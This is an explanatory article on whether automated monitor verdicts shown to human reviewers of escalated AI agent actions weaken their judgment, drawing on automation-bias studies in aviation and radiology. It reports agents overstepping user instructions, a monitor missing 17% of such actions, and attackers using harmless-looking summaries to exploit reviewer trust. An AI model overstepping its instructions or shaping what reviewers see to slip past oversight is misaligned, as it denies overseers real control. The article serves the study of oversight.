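# Do automated verdicts on escalated agent actions weaken human review?

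## Escalations, monitors and verdicts

An agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending files. Human review is a safeguard in which a person approves or rejects an agent's action before it takes effect. Agents often act faster than anyone can check, so developers add a monitor, which is an automated system (often another AI model) that judges whether an action is harmful or unauthorised. An escalation is an action that the software holds back and sends to a human reviewer. The reviewer's screen can also show a verdict, which is the monitor's conclusion about the action. A verdict may alert the reviewer to a danger they would have missed, but it may also lead them to skip the check that the escalation exists for.

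Several companies already route agent actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). OpenAI's Operator agent asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person confirm an action or take it over and change its details. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer.

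### A file request from start to finish

Suppose an employee tells an agent to send the third-quarter sales figures to the company's outside accountants. The agent finds a spreadsheet, attaches it to a draft email and asks permission to send it. The spreadsheet has a second sheet listing staff salaries, which the employee never mentioned and has no right to share.

The monitor receives the employee's instruction and the proposed command. The instruction does ask for figures to go to this recipient, and the monitor returns "likely safe". Company policy requires escalation for every file that leaves the company, whatever the monitor's verdict, so the request goes to a reviewer in the finance department. The reviewer sees the recipient, the file name, the label "likely safe" and two buttons. Opening the spreadsheet would take a minute, but if the reviewer trusts the label and presses "approve"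 without doing so, the salaries in it will be sent to the recipient.

The monitor's mistake in this story is realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The monitor first applies a quick yes-or-no filter, then reasons step by step only about the actions the filter flags. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the full monitor let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a code change, the monitor treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

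On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the same monitor blocked 0.4% by mistake, so its specificity, the share of harmless cases correctly passed, was 99.6%. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases caught, was 83%. Anthropic's monitor mostly replaces the reviewer. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way, and the software brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

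### What a verdict can contain

A verdict on the spreadsheet could consist of any of the following, alone or together:

- a label, such as "likely safe" or "block"
- a score, such as an estimated 4% chance of harm
- an explanation, such as "the user asked for these figures to go to this firm"
- supporting evidence, such as "the recipient is outside the company; the file has two sheets, one named Salaries".

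Labels and scores give the reviewer a conclusion, whereas an evidence-only display shows only the facts the AI found and leaves the reviewer to draw the conclusion. In the example, the explanation repeats the monitor's mistake in a more persuasive form, while the line about the second sheet gives the reviewer the information needed to find that mistake.

When reviewers know they see only flagged actions, they can infer the monitor's verdict from receiving a request at all, even if the verdict label has been removed.

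### Two errors and four cases

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful action or rejecting a harmless one. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful actions that reviewers approve. The monitor gives a false-negative verdict when it misses a problem, as with the salary sheet, and a false-positive verdict when it reports a problem that doesn't exist. Since the reviewer can follow or override any verdict, there are four cases.

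| | Reviewer follows the verdict | Reviewer overrides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision: under-reliance |
| **Verdict is wrong** | Wrong decision: over-reliance, if the reviewer would have decided rightly alone | Right decision: the reviewer corrects the monitor |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance in this sense doesn't show that a verdict did harm, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without it. For example, if nobody in the finance department opens attachments, the reviewer might have approved the salary file with no verdict on the screen. Over-reliance here therefore has a stricter meaning, which is following the AI when it is wrong and the person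 would otherwise have done better. To establish it, a researcher has to know the person's unaided judgment, meaning the decision they would reach without seeing a verdict.

Counting how often people agree with the AI is not an adequate substitute. If a monitor is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who copies every verdict will also be right 95% of the time without opening a single file. Raees and Papangelis likewise object that agreement does not show whether a person can tell good advice from bad or merely complies.

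Automation bias and anchoring can both produce over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information, by acting on its errors or by missing what it misses. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a value or answer seen beforehand. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on the oversight of agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe anchoring as an effect of order, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. The two tendencies can act together, but they call for different remedies. Showing the verdict after reviewers have formed their own judgment should weaken anchoring, but it may do little for a reviewer who reaches a sound judgment, then sees the verdict and defers to it.

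### Origins in aviation and human-factors research

These ideas come from research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators lose skill and grasp of the situation as a system does more by itself, and so become less prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues now apply this idea to agents. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) recounts that Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, then studied the effect in students. Her final report to NASA, *Automation*, separates omission errors,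 where people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, from commission errors, where people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary indications.

A mistaken "likely safe" verdict resembles both an omission error and a commission error. The monitor has missed a problem, as in an omission error, but the screen also shows the reviewer an assurance, whereas the cockpit aid simply gave no alert. For approval screens, it is therefore clearer to describe mistaken verdicts as false negatives or false positives.

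According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse. These alarms often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Agent monitors also raise false alarms, as Anthropic's error rates can illustrate. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the monitor would flag 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Roughly five flags in six would be false alarms despite a specificity of 99.6%, and a reviewer who saw them all might well learn to approve flagged actions without checking them.

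### Three meanings of "degrades"

Saying that a verdict degrades human judgment can mean that reviewers who see the verdict do worse than unaided reviewers when the verdict is wrong, worse than unaided reviewers overall, or worse than the monitor alone. A single experiment can support one of these claims and contradict another.

In Skitka's first study, 80 students performed a simulated flight task, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, gave a wrong directive on another six, and was right on the remaining 88. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

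| Meaning of "degrades" | With the aid | Compared with | Worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the unaided person where the aid is wrong | 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events missed | 0.18 missed by unaided students | Yes |
| Worse than the unaided person overall | 88.67 of 100 events handled correctly | 83.68 for unaided students | No |
| Worse than the aid alone | 88.67 of 100 events handled correctly | 88 for the aid alone | No, about level |

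The overall gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. Aided students handled 83.03 of these correctly, and unaided students 71.85. That gain of about eleven correct responses outweighed the loss of about six on the twelve events where the aid was wrong.

An overall score is a poor guide for approvals because it treats every error alike, and reviewers face a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. A label could raise their overall accuracy by reducing needless rejections of harmless actions, even while the unsafe approval rate went up. Comparing aided reviewers with the monitor alone measures what the person contributes. Skitka's aided students did about as well as the aid would have done without them, which is a weak result for an arrangement meant to catch the aid's mistakes.

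The sections below sort findings from radiology, fact-checking and agent approvals by these three meanings. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from mixing the three.

Distrusting the aid did not stop the students from following its wrong directives. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were, and they still followed 3.92 of the six wrong ones. Alberdi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from breast screening, where automation bias could coexist with reported mistrust of the software. They consider "complacency" too simple an explanation. For instance, false prompts take up time and attention that the person reading the image then lacks for searching the rest of it. That person may also begin to demand stronger signs of disease before acting without a prompt. Both can happen to people who are neither careless nor credulous,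 so telling people to be less trusting may not address the cause.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article applies to an approval screen only if the system behind it is high-risk. Under paragraph 4(b), in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output.

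The provision does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for what a screen must do to meet the "remain aware" requirement.

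Awareness may also be the wrong target. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Skitka's second study, with 144 students, partly supports their argument, since it suggests that awareness helps people resist an aid's wrong directives more than it helps them notice what the aid has missed. Students whose training had covered both kinds of error followed 2.59 of the aid's six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The same training made no difference to how they handled events that the aid failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect on either kind of error.

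### Why radiology is the main source of evidence

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Detection software marks areas of the same images that may be cancerous, but the reader still makes the decision. This closely resembles an escalation, because software assesses a case and a person who can see both the case and the software's output has to decide. Biopsies and later examinations usually establish whether the patient had cancer, so researchers can identify the cases the software got wrong and have professionals read them with and without its output.

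There is much less data on agent approvals. Anthropic's set of real overstepping actions contained only 52 examples, because for each one an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to record and label it. There are more general experiments on AI advice, but 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, whereas radiologists are experts doing their own job.

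The comparison with mammography has limits. The older screening software only marked places on an image, and its makers did not intend the marks as a diagnosis, whereas "likely safe" is a conclusion about the whole action. Mammogram readers also don't face an adversary, while an attacker who gains influence over an agent can shape what the reviewer sees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit the reviewer's automation bias.

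## What wrong AI readings do to radiologists

To measure the effect of a wrong AI reading, some researchers compare radiologists' answers when the AI is wrong with their answers when it is right. Others have the same radiologists read with and without AI. Only a comparison with unaided reading can show over-reliance in the strict sense, and one of the most widely cited experiments in this field does not include that comparison.

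### Following a suggested category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). On this standard scale, categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Doctors use the category to decide the patient's next steps, but it is not a diagnosis.

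The researchers chose the suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 (30%) were wrong.

| Readers | Mean experience with mammography | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
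| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the figures for experience and reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with reading without AI. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If these readers would have found the correct category half the time without AI, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right suggestions raised it by about 30. If they would have found it 75% of the time, harm from wrong suggestions accounts for nearly the whole gap.

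Judging by the table, the right suggestions seem to have helped considerably. With them, radiologists who had five months of practice scored almost as well as colleagues with eleven years, which they probably would not have done unaided. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. Even so, the wrong suggestions very likely did some harm. A score of 19.8% is about what random guessing among five categories would give, and radiologists reading alone would be very unlikely to do so badly.

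The AI alone was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of them, moderately experienced readers on 64% and very experienced readers on 71%. On these figures, most of the radiologists did worse than the system they were supposed to check. This comparison is a poor guide to practice, however, because the researchers chose the AI's 70% accuracy themselves. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that real systems err far less often and that no patient's care depended on these readings.

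Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this effect, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Their low confidence in themselves may help explain this. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill at assigning categories a median of two.

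Some of this deference is not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate regardless of its label. Telling reviewers that a verdict comes from a fallible program may therefore do little to reduce their deference to it.

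### Cancers that the software missed

An experiment from Nottingham, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), does include unaided reading. Its ten readers came from the breast screening programme of the UK's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first interpreted 60 cases without AI, then interpreted the same cases six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The software marks suspicious areas and gives each mark a score of up to 100. In the experiment, it displayed every mark that scored ten or more.

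The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It had marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 women without cancer, it had wrongly marked 14 and left six unmarked. Its output was therefore wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, or 47%. Tissue tests or three years of follow-up had established who had cancer.

| Median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
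| Specificity on the 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked | 21% | 39% |

Working alone, the median reader found ten of the 14 cancers the software missed, but with the software running, that fell to between five and six. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, since the readers could find most of these cancers without the software, and it removed nearly half of what they could have added to it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a similar, older result, in which incorrect prompts from earlier detection software led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly unaided.

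The order of the sessions weakens the conclusion. Every reader worked first without AI and then with it, so the effect of the software can't be separated from anything else that changed in those six weeks. Memory of the cases is an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped the readers. A general reluctance to recall patients in the second session is harder to rule out, because readers who recall fewer women will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, as the table shows.

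To help separate the explanations, the researchers could have started half of the readers with AI, or compared recalls between sessions for the 26 cancers that the software had marked. If readers recalled those cancers just as often in the second session, general reluctance could not explain the losses elsewhere. The software left only six healthy cases unmarked, which is too few to check specificity. For now, the experiment gives good evidence that readers may miss cancers the software leaves unmarked, but a less secure estimate of how large that risk is. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only one company's product, on readers with little experience of AI.

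### What the eye tracker recorded

The Nottingham team also recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Their pauses were also slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, in cases where the software was wrong. The team's abstract reports these shorter pauses for the false marks, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper in *Radiology*, reports them for the missed cancers.

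The abstract is probably right. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the paper as interpreting the change as "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive prompts. Hall also quotes the authors as saying that gaze changed only where the AI was wrong. This counts against general reluctance as the whole explanation, because tired or hurried readers would presumably have looked differently at every kind of case.

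The paper also suggests that reduced search effort led to the undetected cancers. The measured reduction is too small to support that claim on its own. Fixations became about 6% less frequent, while sensitivity on the same cases fell by almost half. A radiologist can miss a cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it, and fixations per second can't distinguish the two. They also need different remedies. A reviewer who never opens a file needs a reason to open it, while one who opens it and then trusts the label needs help weighing what it contains.

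### Did low scores reassure the readers?

The rise in specificity seems encouraging. When the software marked something harmless, readers cleared the case more often than they had without the software. The authors concluded that people may dismiss false-positive suggestions, and that companies should therefore concentrate on reducing misses. Hall takes the result as a sign that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of the software's marks.

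Two features of the experiment make this interpretation doubtful. First, the median reader, working unaided, wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, a specificity of only 21%. Second, most of the software's false alarms were on cases where people raised them too. A false mark can do harm only when the reader would otherwise have passed the case, and unaided readers passed few of these cases.

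The software also showed its scores. AuntMinnie reproduces one of the normal mammograms from the paper, on which the software placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the case as a false positive because every mark reached the display threshold of 10%. But a reader who was already worried about the image may have taken a score of 35% to mean "probably nothing".

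Radiologists do appear to use low scores in this way. Jessie Gommers, who led a Dutch experiment with a different product, said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that a low score "likely reassured radiologists", so they moved more quickly through clearly normal cases. That product classed an examination as low risk when its highest score was under 40. If the Nottingham readers treated their scores similarly, they were following the AI, not overriding its false alarms, and both main results occurred because people recalled fewer patients when the software's output suggested low risk.

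One published image cannot settle the question. Breaking down the 14 false-positive cases by score would help considerably, as would repeating the experiment with the scores hidden. Until then, it would be unwise to treat this experiment as proof that experts dismiss false alarms. On an approval screen, a flag labeled "12% risk" may make a reviewer less careful than no flag would.

False marks also took up time. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds when the software displayed no marks to 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. The authors therefore warned against reducing misses by adding marks. This is hard to avoid, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the threshold for marking, which adds marks.

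### False alarms and inexperienced readers

False positives did more harm in a study of brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans of brain arteries. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in one of these arteries, which may bleed if it bursts. Three radiologists had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists. In ten of the scans, commercial software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. In the other ten, it had marked real aneurysms and made no mistakes.

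This design avoids the problem of fixed order. The researchers split the scans into two sets, and in each session a reader had AI for one set but not the other. At least four weeks later, the reader saw all the scans again with the conditions swapped. Before starting, the researchers showed every reader five examples in which the software was right and told them to look at its marks before the original images.

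Readers rated each artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). For the ten structures that the software had wrongly marked, the results differed sharply by experience:

| Readers | Rated "certainly not present" without AI | Rated "certainly not present" with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI without AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
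| 3 moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 3 very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Only the changes among inexperienced readers were statistically significant. Most of the ratings that rose were for arteries the same reader had confidently called normal without AI, so the marks affected more than the doubtful cases.

Across all 20 scans, the software raised readers' sensitivity from 88% to 97%, left specificity at 79%, and cut the average reading time from 179 seconds to 136. The inexperienced group gained most, finding every aneurysm with AI but only 69% of them without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readers this drop could be due to chance. These three readers did worse with the software than without it where it was wrong, but were much better at finding aneurysms overall.

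The very experienced readers still faced outside pressure, even though their ratings held steady. Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding marked by AI even if they doubted it. One added that referring doctors become uneasy about such findings, so the radiologist has to justify any disagreement. In a hospital, a false mark could therefore change what a radiologist does even if the radiologist doesn't believe it. A reviewer who must answer to a manager for overriding a "block" verdict would be in a similar position.

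### A right category and a wrong decision

In October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues examined this gap between judgment and action in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They recruited 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to read 15 invented breast cases that a language model wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case included a written description of the findings but no images, along with a sentence such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation of that figure.

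Every case had two versions, one with a correct estimate and one with an estimate in the wrong risk band. Each resident saw only one version of a case, and half of the 300 readings carried a wrong estimate. Because the same cases appeared in both versions, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the results, as it might in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The residents again read no cases without AI, so the results show how much readings differed between correct and wrong estimates, but not how much harm the wrong ones did.

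Residents assigned a BI-RADS category and then chose what to do, for example a biopsy or a return to yearly screening. They chose the correct management in 84.0% of readings with right estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. The share of readings with the correct category fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop could be due to chance.

According to the paper, trainees often keep their own reading of the findings but defer to the AI on the decision. When residents had the right category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% still followed the AI on management. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

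The paper's totals contradict that contrast. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents chose the right management in 101 of 150 readings and the right category in 93, so readings with the right management but the wrong category outnumber those with the right category but the wrong management by eight. The 4.3% may count something narrower, such as residents who copied the AI's category, but the paper does not describe it that way. Its claim that wrong estimates sway management decisions more readily than categories is therefore unproven.

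The 19.4% is still informative. It means that in about 18 of 93 readings, a resident had classified the case correctly but still made the decision that the wrong estimate pointed to. Some residents might have made the same mistake without an estimate, and since each resident saw a case only once, nobody observed a resident changing a decision. Tests of an approval screen should record what reviewers decide as well as what they notice, because a reviewer could correctly report that a spreadsheet has a second sheet with salaries and still approve sending it.

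The residents had some sense of which estimates were wrong. Their median confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 4 for correct estimates and 2 for wrong ones. As with Skitka's students, some distrust of the aid did not stop them from following it.

### Better detection with a narrower search

In the studies described so far, researchers either planted the errors or chose cases rich in them. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested a working system with 12 screening radiologists from ten institutions in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both unaided and with AI that scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100.

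The radiologists did better with the software. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although either change alone could be due to chance. Reading took about 30 seconds with or without the software. This AI did not degrade judgment in the second meaning of "degrades", which is making people worse overall than they are unaided.

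It did change how the radiologists searched:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer or other lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at it | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. With the software, radiologists apparently did not look at the right place any sooner, but they looked at it for longer and paid less attention to the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it is when the software has marked the right place. If the cancer is in the part of the image that the radiologist now skips, the same habit causes a miss.

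The difference between the Dutch and the British results may therefore come largely from the cases. In Nottingham the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, far more than one would expect from a system good enough to buy. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, similarly compares the Nottingham paper with one that *Radiology* published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to the person reading beside the algorithm, but the same person could read better with the software on one set of cases and worse on another because the software is right more often on the first.

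According to RSNA, Gommers acknowledges that reliance on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because AI can now read mammograms as well as radiologists do. High accuracy makes such errors rarer, but no easier to catch and possibly harder. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced colleagues used to a good system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

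Another study with a working system found much smaller shifts than the experiments with planted errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents assess 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the residents reviewed the same images with the AI's output and their own earlier answers. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Their sensitivity to suspicious cases, measured against two experts' joint assessment, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

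These residents had three to twelve months of breast imaging experience, about as little as the readers in Cologne whom wrong suggestions had badly misled. Seeing their own first answers may have helped them resist wrong suggestions, but the AI's errors were also ordinary ones, not planted, and the study cannot separate these explanations. It also had no second reading without AI, so part of the improvement might have come from looking at the images again.

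### How far experience protects

Every experiment that compared groups by experience found that the less experienced readers followed wrong output more. How much protection experience gave varied widely.

| Experiment | Measure | Less experienced readers | More experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right category, with right and then with wrong suggestions | 79.7% to 19.8% | 82.3% to 45.5% |
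| Kim and colleagues | False findings rated "certainly not present", without and then with AI | 63.3% to 23.3% | 63.3% to 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right management, with right and then with wrong estimates | 77.3% to 45.3% | 90.7% to 89.3% |
| Taib and colleagues | Sensitivity on cancers the AI missed, without and then with AI | None took part | 71% to 39% |

Years of experience do not explain the pattern. The advanced residents in the third row had completed only a training rotation in breast imaging, but wrong estimates hardly affected them. The very experienced group in the first row had read mammograms for about eleven years and still lost 37 points.

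The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. The residents worked from written findings, so they could not overlook anything, and anyone who knew the rules could work out the answer and see that the estimate was wrong. The radiologists in Cologne had to judge an image, where even experts disagree about the category and a confident suggestion is harder to refute. Experience seems to protect people when it lets them work out the answer independently. If so, a skilled programmer may reject a wrong verdict on a fully visible command but be much more likely to accept one when the danger is in a file that would take ten minutes to read. None of these experiments tested this directly, and some of the experienced groups had as few as three members.

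Wrong AI output often does the most harm to the same readers whom correct output helps most, as it did with the inexperienced aneurysm readers. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on chest images, compares several earlier experiments and reports the same pattern among junior doctors. Taking the AI away from beginners would therefore protect them from its errors but lead them to make more of their own.

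In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. These drops are much smaller than the one in Cologne, so no single study's figure should be taken as the size of automation bias.

### Why misses may do more damage than false alarms

The experienced readers in Munich resisted false marks, while the experienced readers in Nottingham lost almost half of their sensitivity to cancers that the software had missed. This may be because a mark gives an expert something specific to examine. For example, a neuroradiologist can look at a marked artery and recognise a harmless loop. When the software marks nothing, the expert has no particular spot to re-examine and may never use that skill.

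The evidence for this asymmetry is limited. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms, and the encouraging Nottingham result on false alarms is open to the objections about low scores and poor unaided specificity. Early-stage residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did show the expected difference. Their correct decisions fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate for a cancer was too low, and from 76% to 48% when the estimate for a benign case was too high. But when the researchers analysed all the residents together, they found no reliable difference between types of case.

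A miss has worse consequences than a false alarm because it is less likely to be caught. A false alarm usually leads to another examination, which costs money and causes worry but gives someone a chance to notice the mistake. After a miss, the patient goes home and nobody looks again until the next screening or the first symptoms. The same is true when a person reviews an agent's requests. If the reviewer rejects a harmless email, it is delayed and the employee will probably complain. But a reviewer who approves a harmful one may never hear about it, and cannot recall the attached file.

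Users may also be least watchful for findings the software misses. Many of the aneurysm readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch everything, and they showed little concern about what it might have missed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which the sensitivity of such systems ranged from 67% to 100%.

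## How people combine a verdict with their own evidence

In the experiments above, some radiologists followed bad AI readings and others gained little from good ones. To tell which of them used the AI badly, researchers need a standard for how much a verdict should change a person's judgment.

### How an ideal reviewer would update

The standard is easiest to state in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 5% chance of harm is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, how often it appears when an action is harmful divided by how often it appears when the action is harmless. This is Bayes' rule, and economists call someone who applies it correctly a Bayesian.

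Suppose 5% of escalated file transfers are harmful and the company wants reviewers to reject any transfer with more than a 10% chance of harm. A reviewer gets a request to send sales figures. The text looks normal, but the file is much larger than last quarter's. If requests like this are four times as common among harmful transfers as among harmless ones, the odds of harm rise to 0.21, which is a 17% chance.

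The monitor's verdict is "safe". Across all transfers, it gives this verdict for 20% of the harmful ones and nearly all of the harmless ones, so the verdict's likelihood ratio is about 0.2. Multiplying by 0.2 lowers the chance of harm to 4%, and the reviewer approves the transfer.

That calculation is wrong if the monitor has read the same text as the reviewer. Most of the harmful transfers the monitor catches contain suspicious text, and the reviewer already knows that this transfer does not. If the monitor returns "safe" for 70% of harmful transfers with normal-looking text, the correct multiplier is 0.7.

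| Stage | Odds of harm | Chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the request | 0.053 | 5% | |
| After the reviewer's own evidence (× 4) | 0.21 | 17% | Reject |
| After "safe", if it were independent evidence (× 0.2) | 0.04 | 4% | Approve |
| After "safe", given what the reviewer already knows (× 0.7) | 0.15 | 13% | Reject |

Agreement between two independent sources can justify a large change of mind. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI both looked at the same X-ray, the second flag adds much less evidence.

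### Patient histories helped, but AI predictions did not

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far radiologists depart from this standard. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and used chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and with both. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists reported their own probabilities and said whether to treat or follow up.

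Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of every answer by its agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Other ways of setting this standard gave similar results.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their answers came no closer to the experts' on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Part of this small gain may arise because the experts who set the standard had also read the histories.

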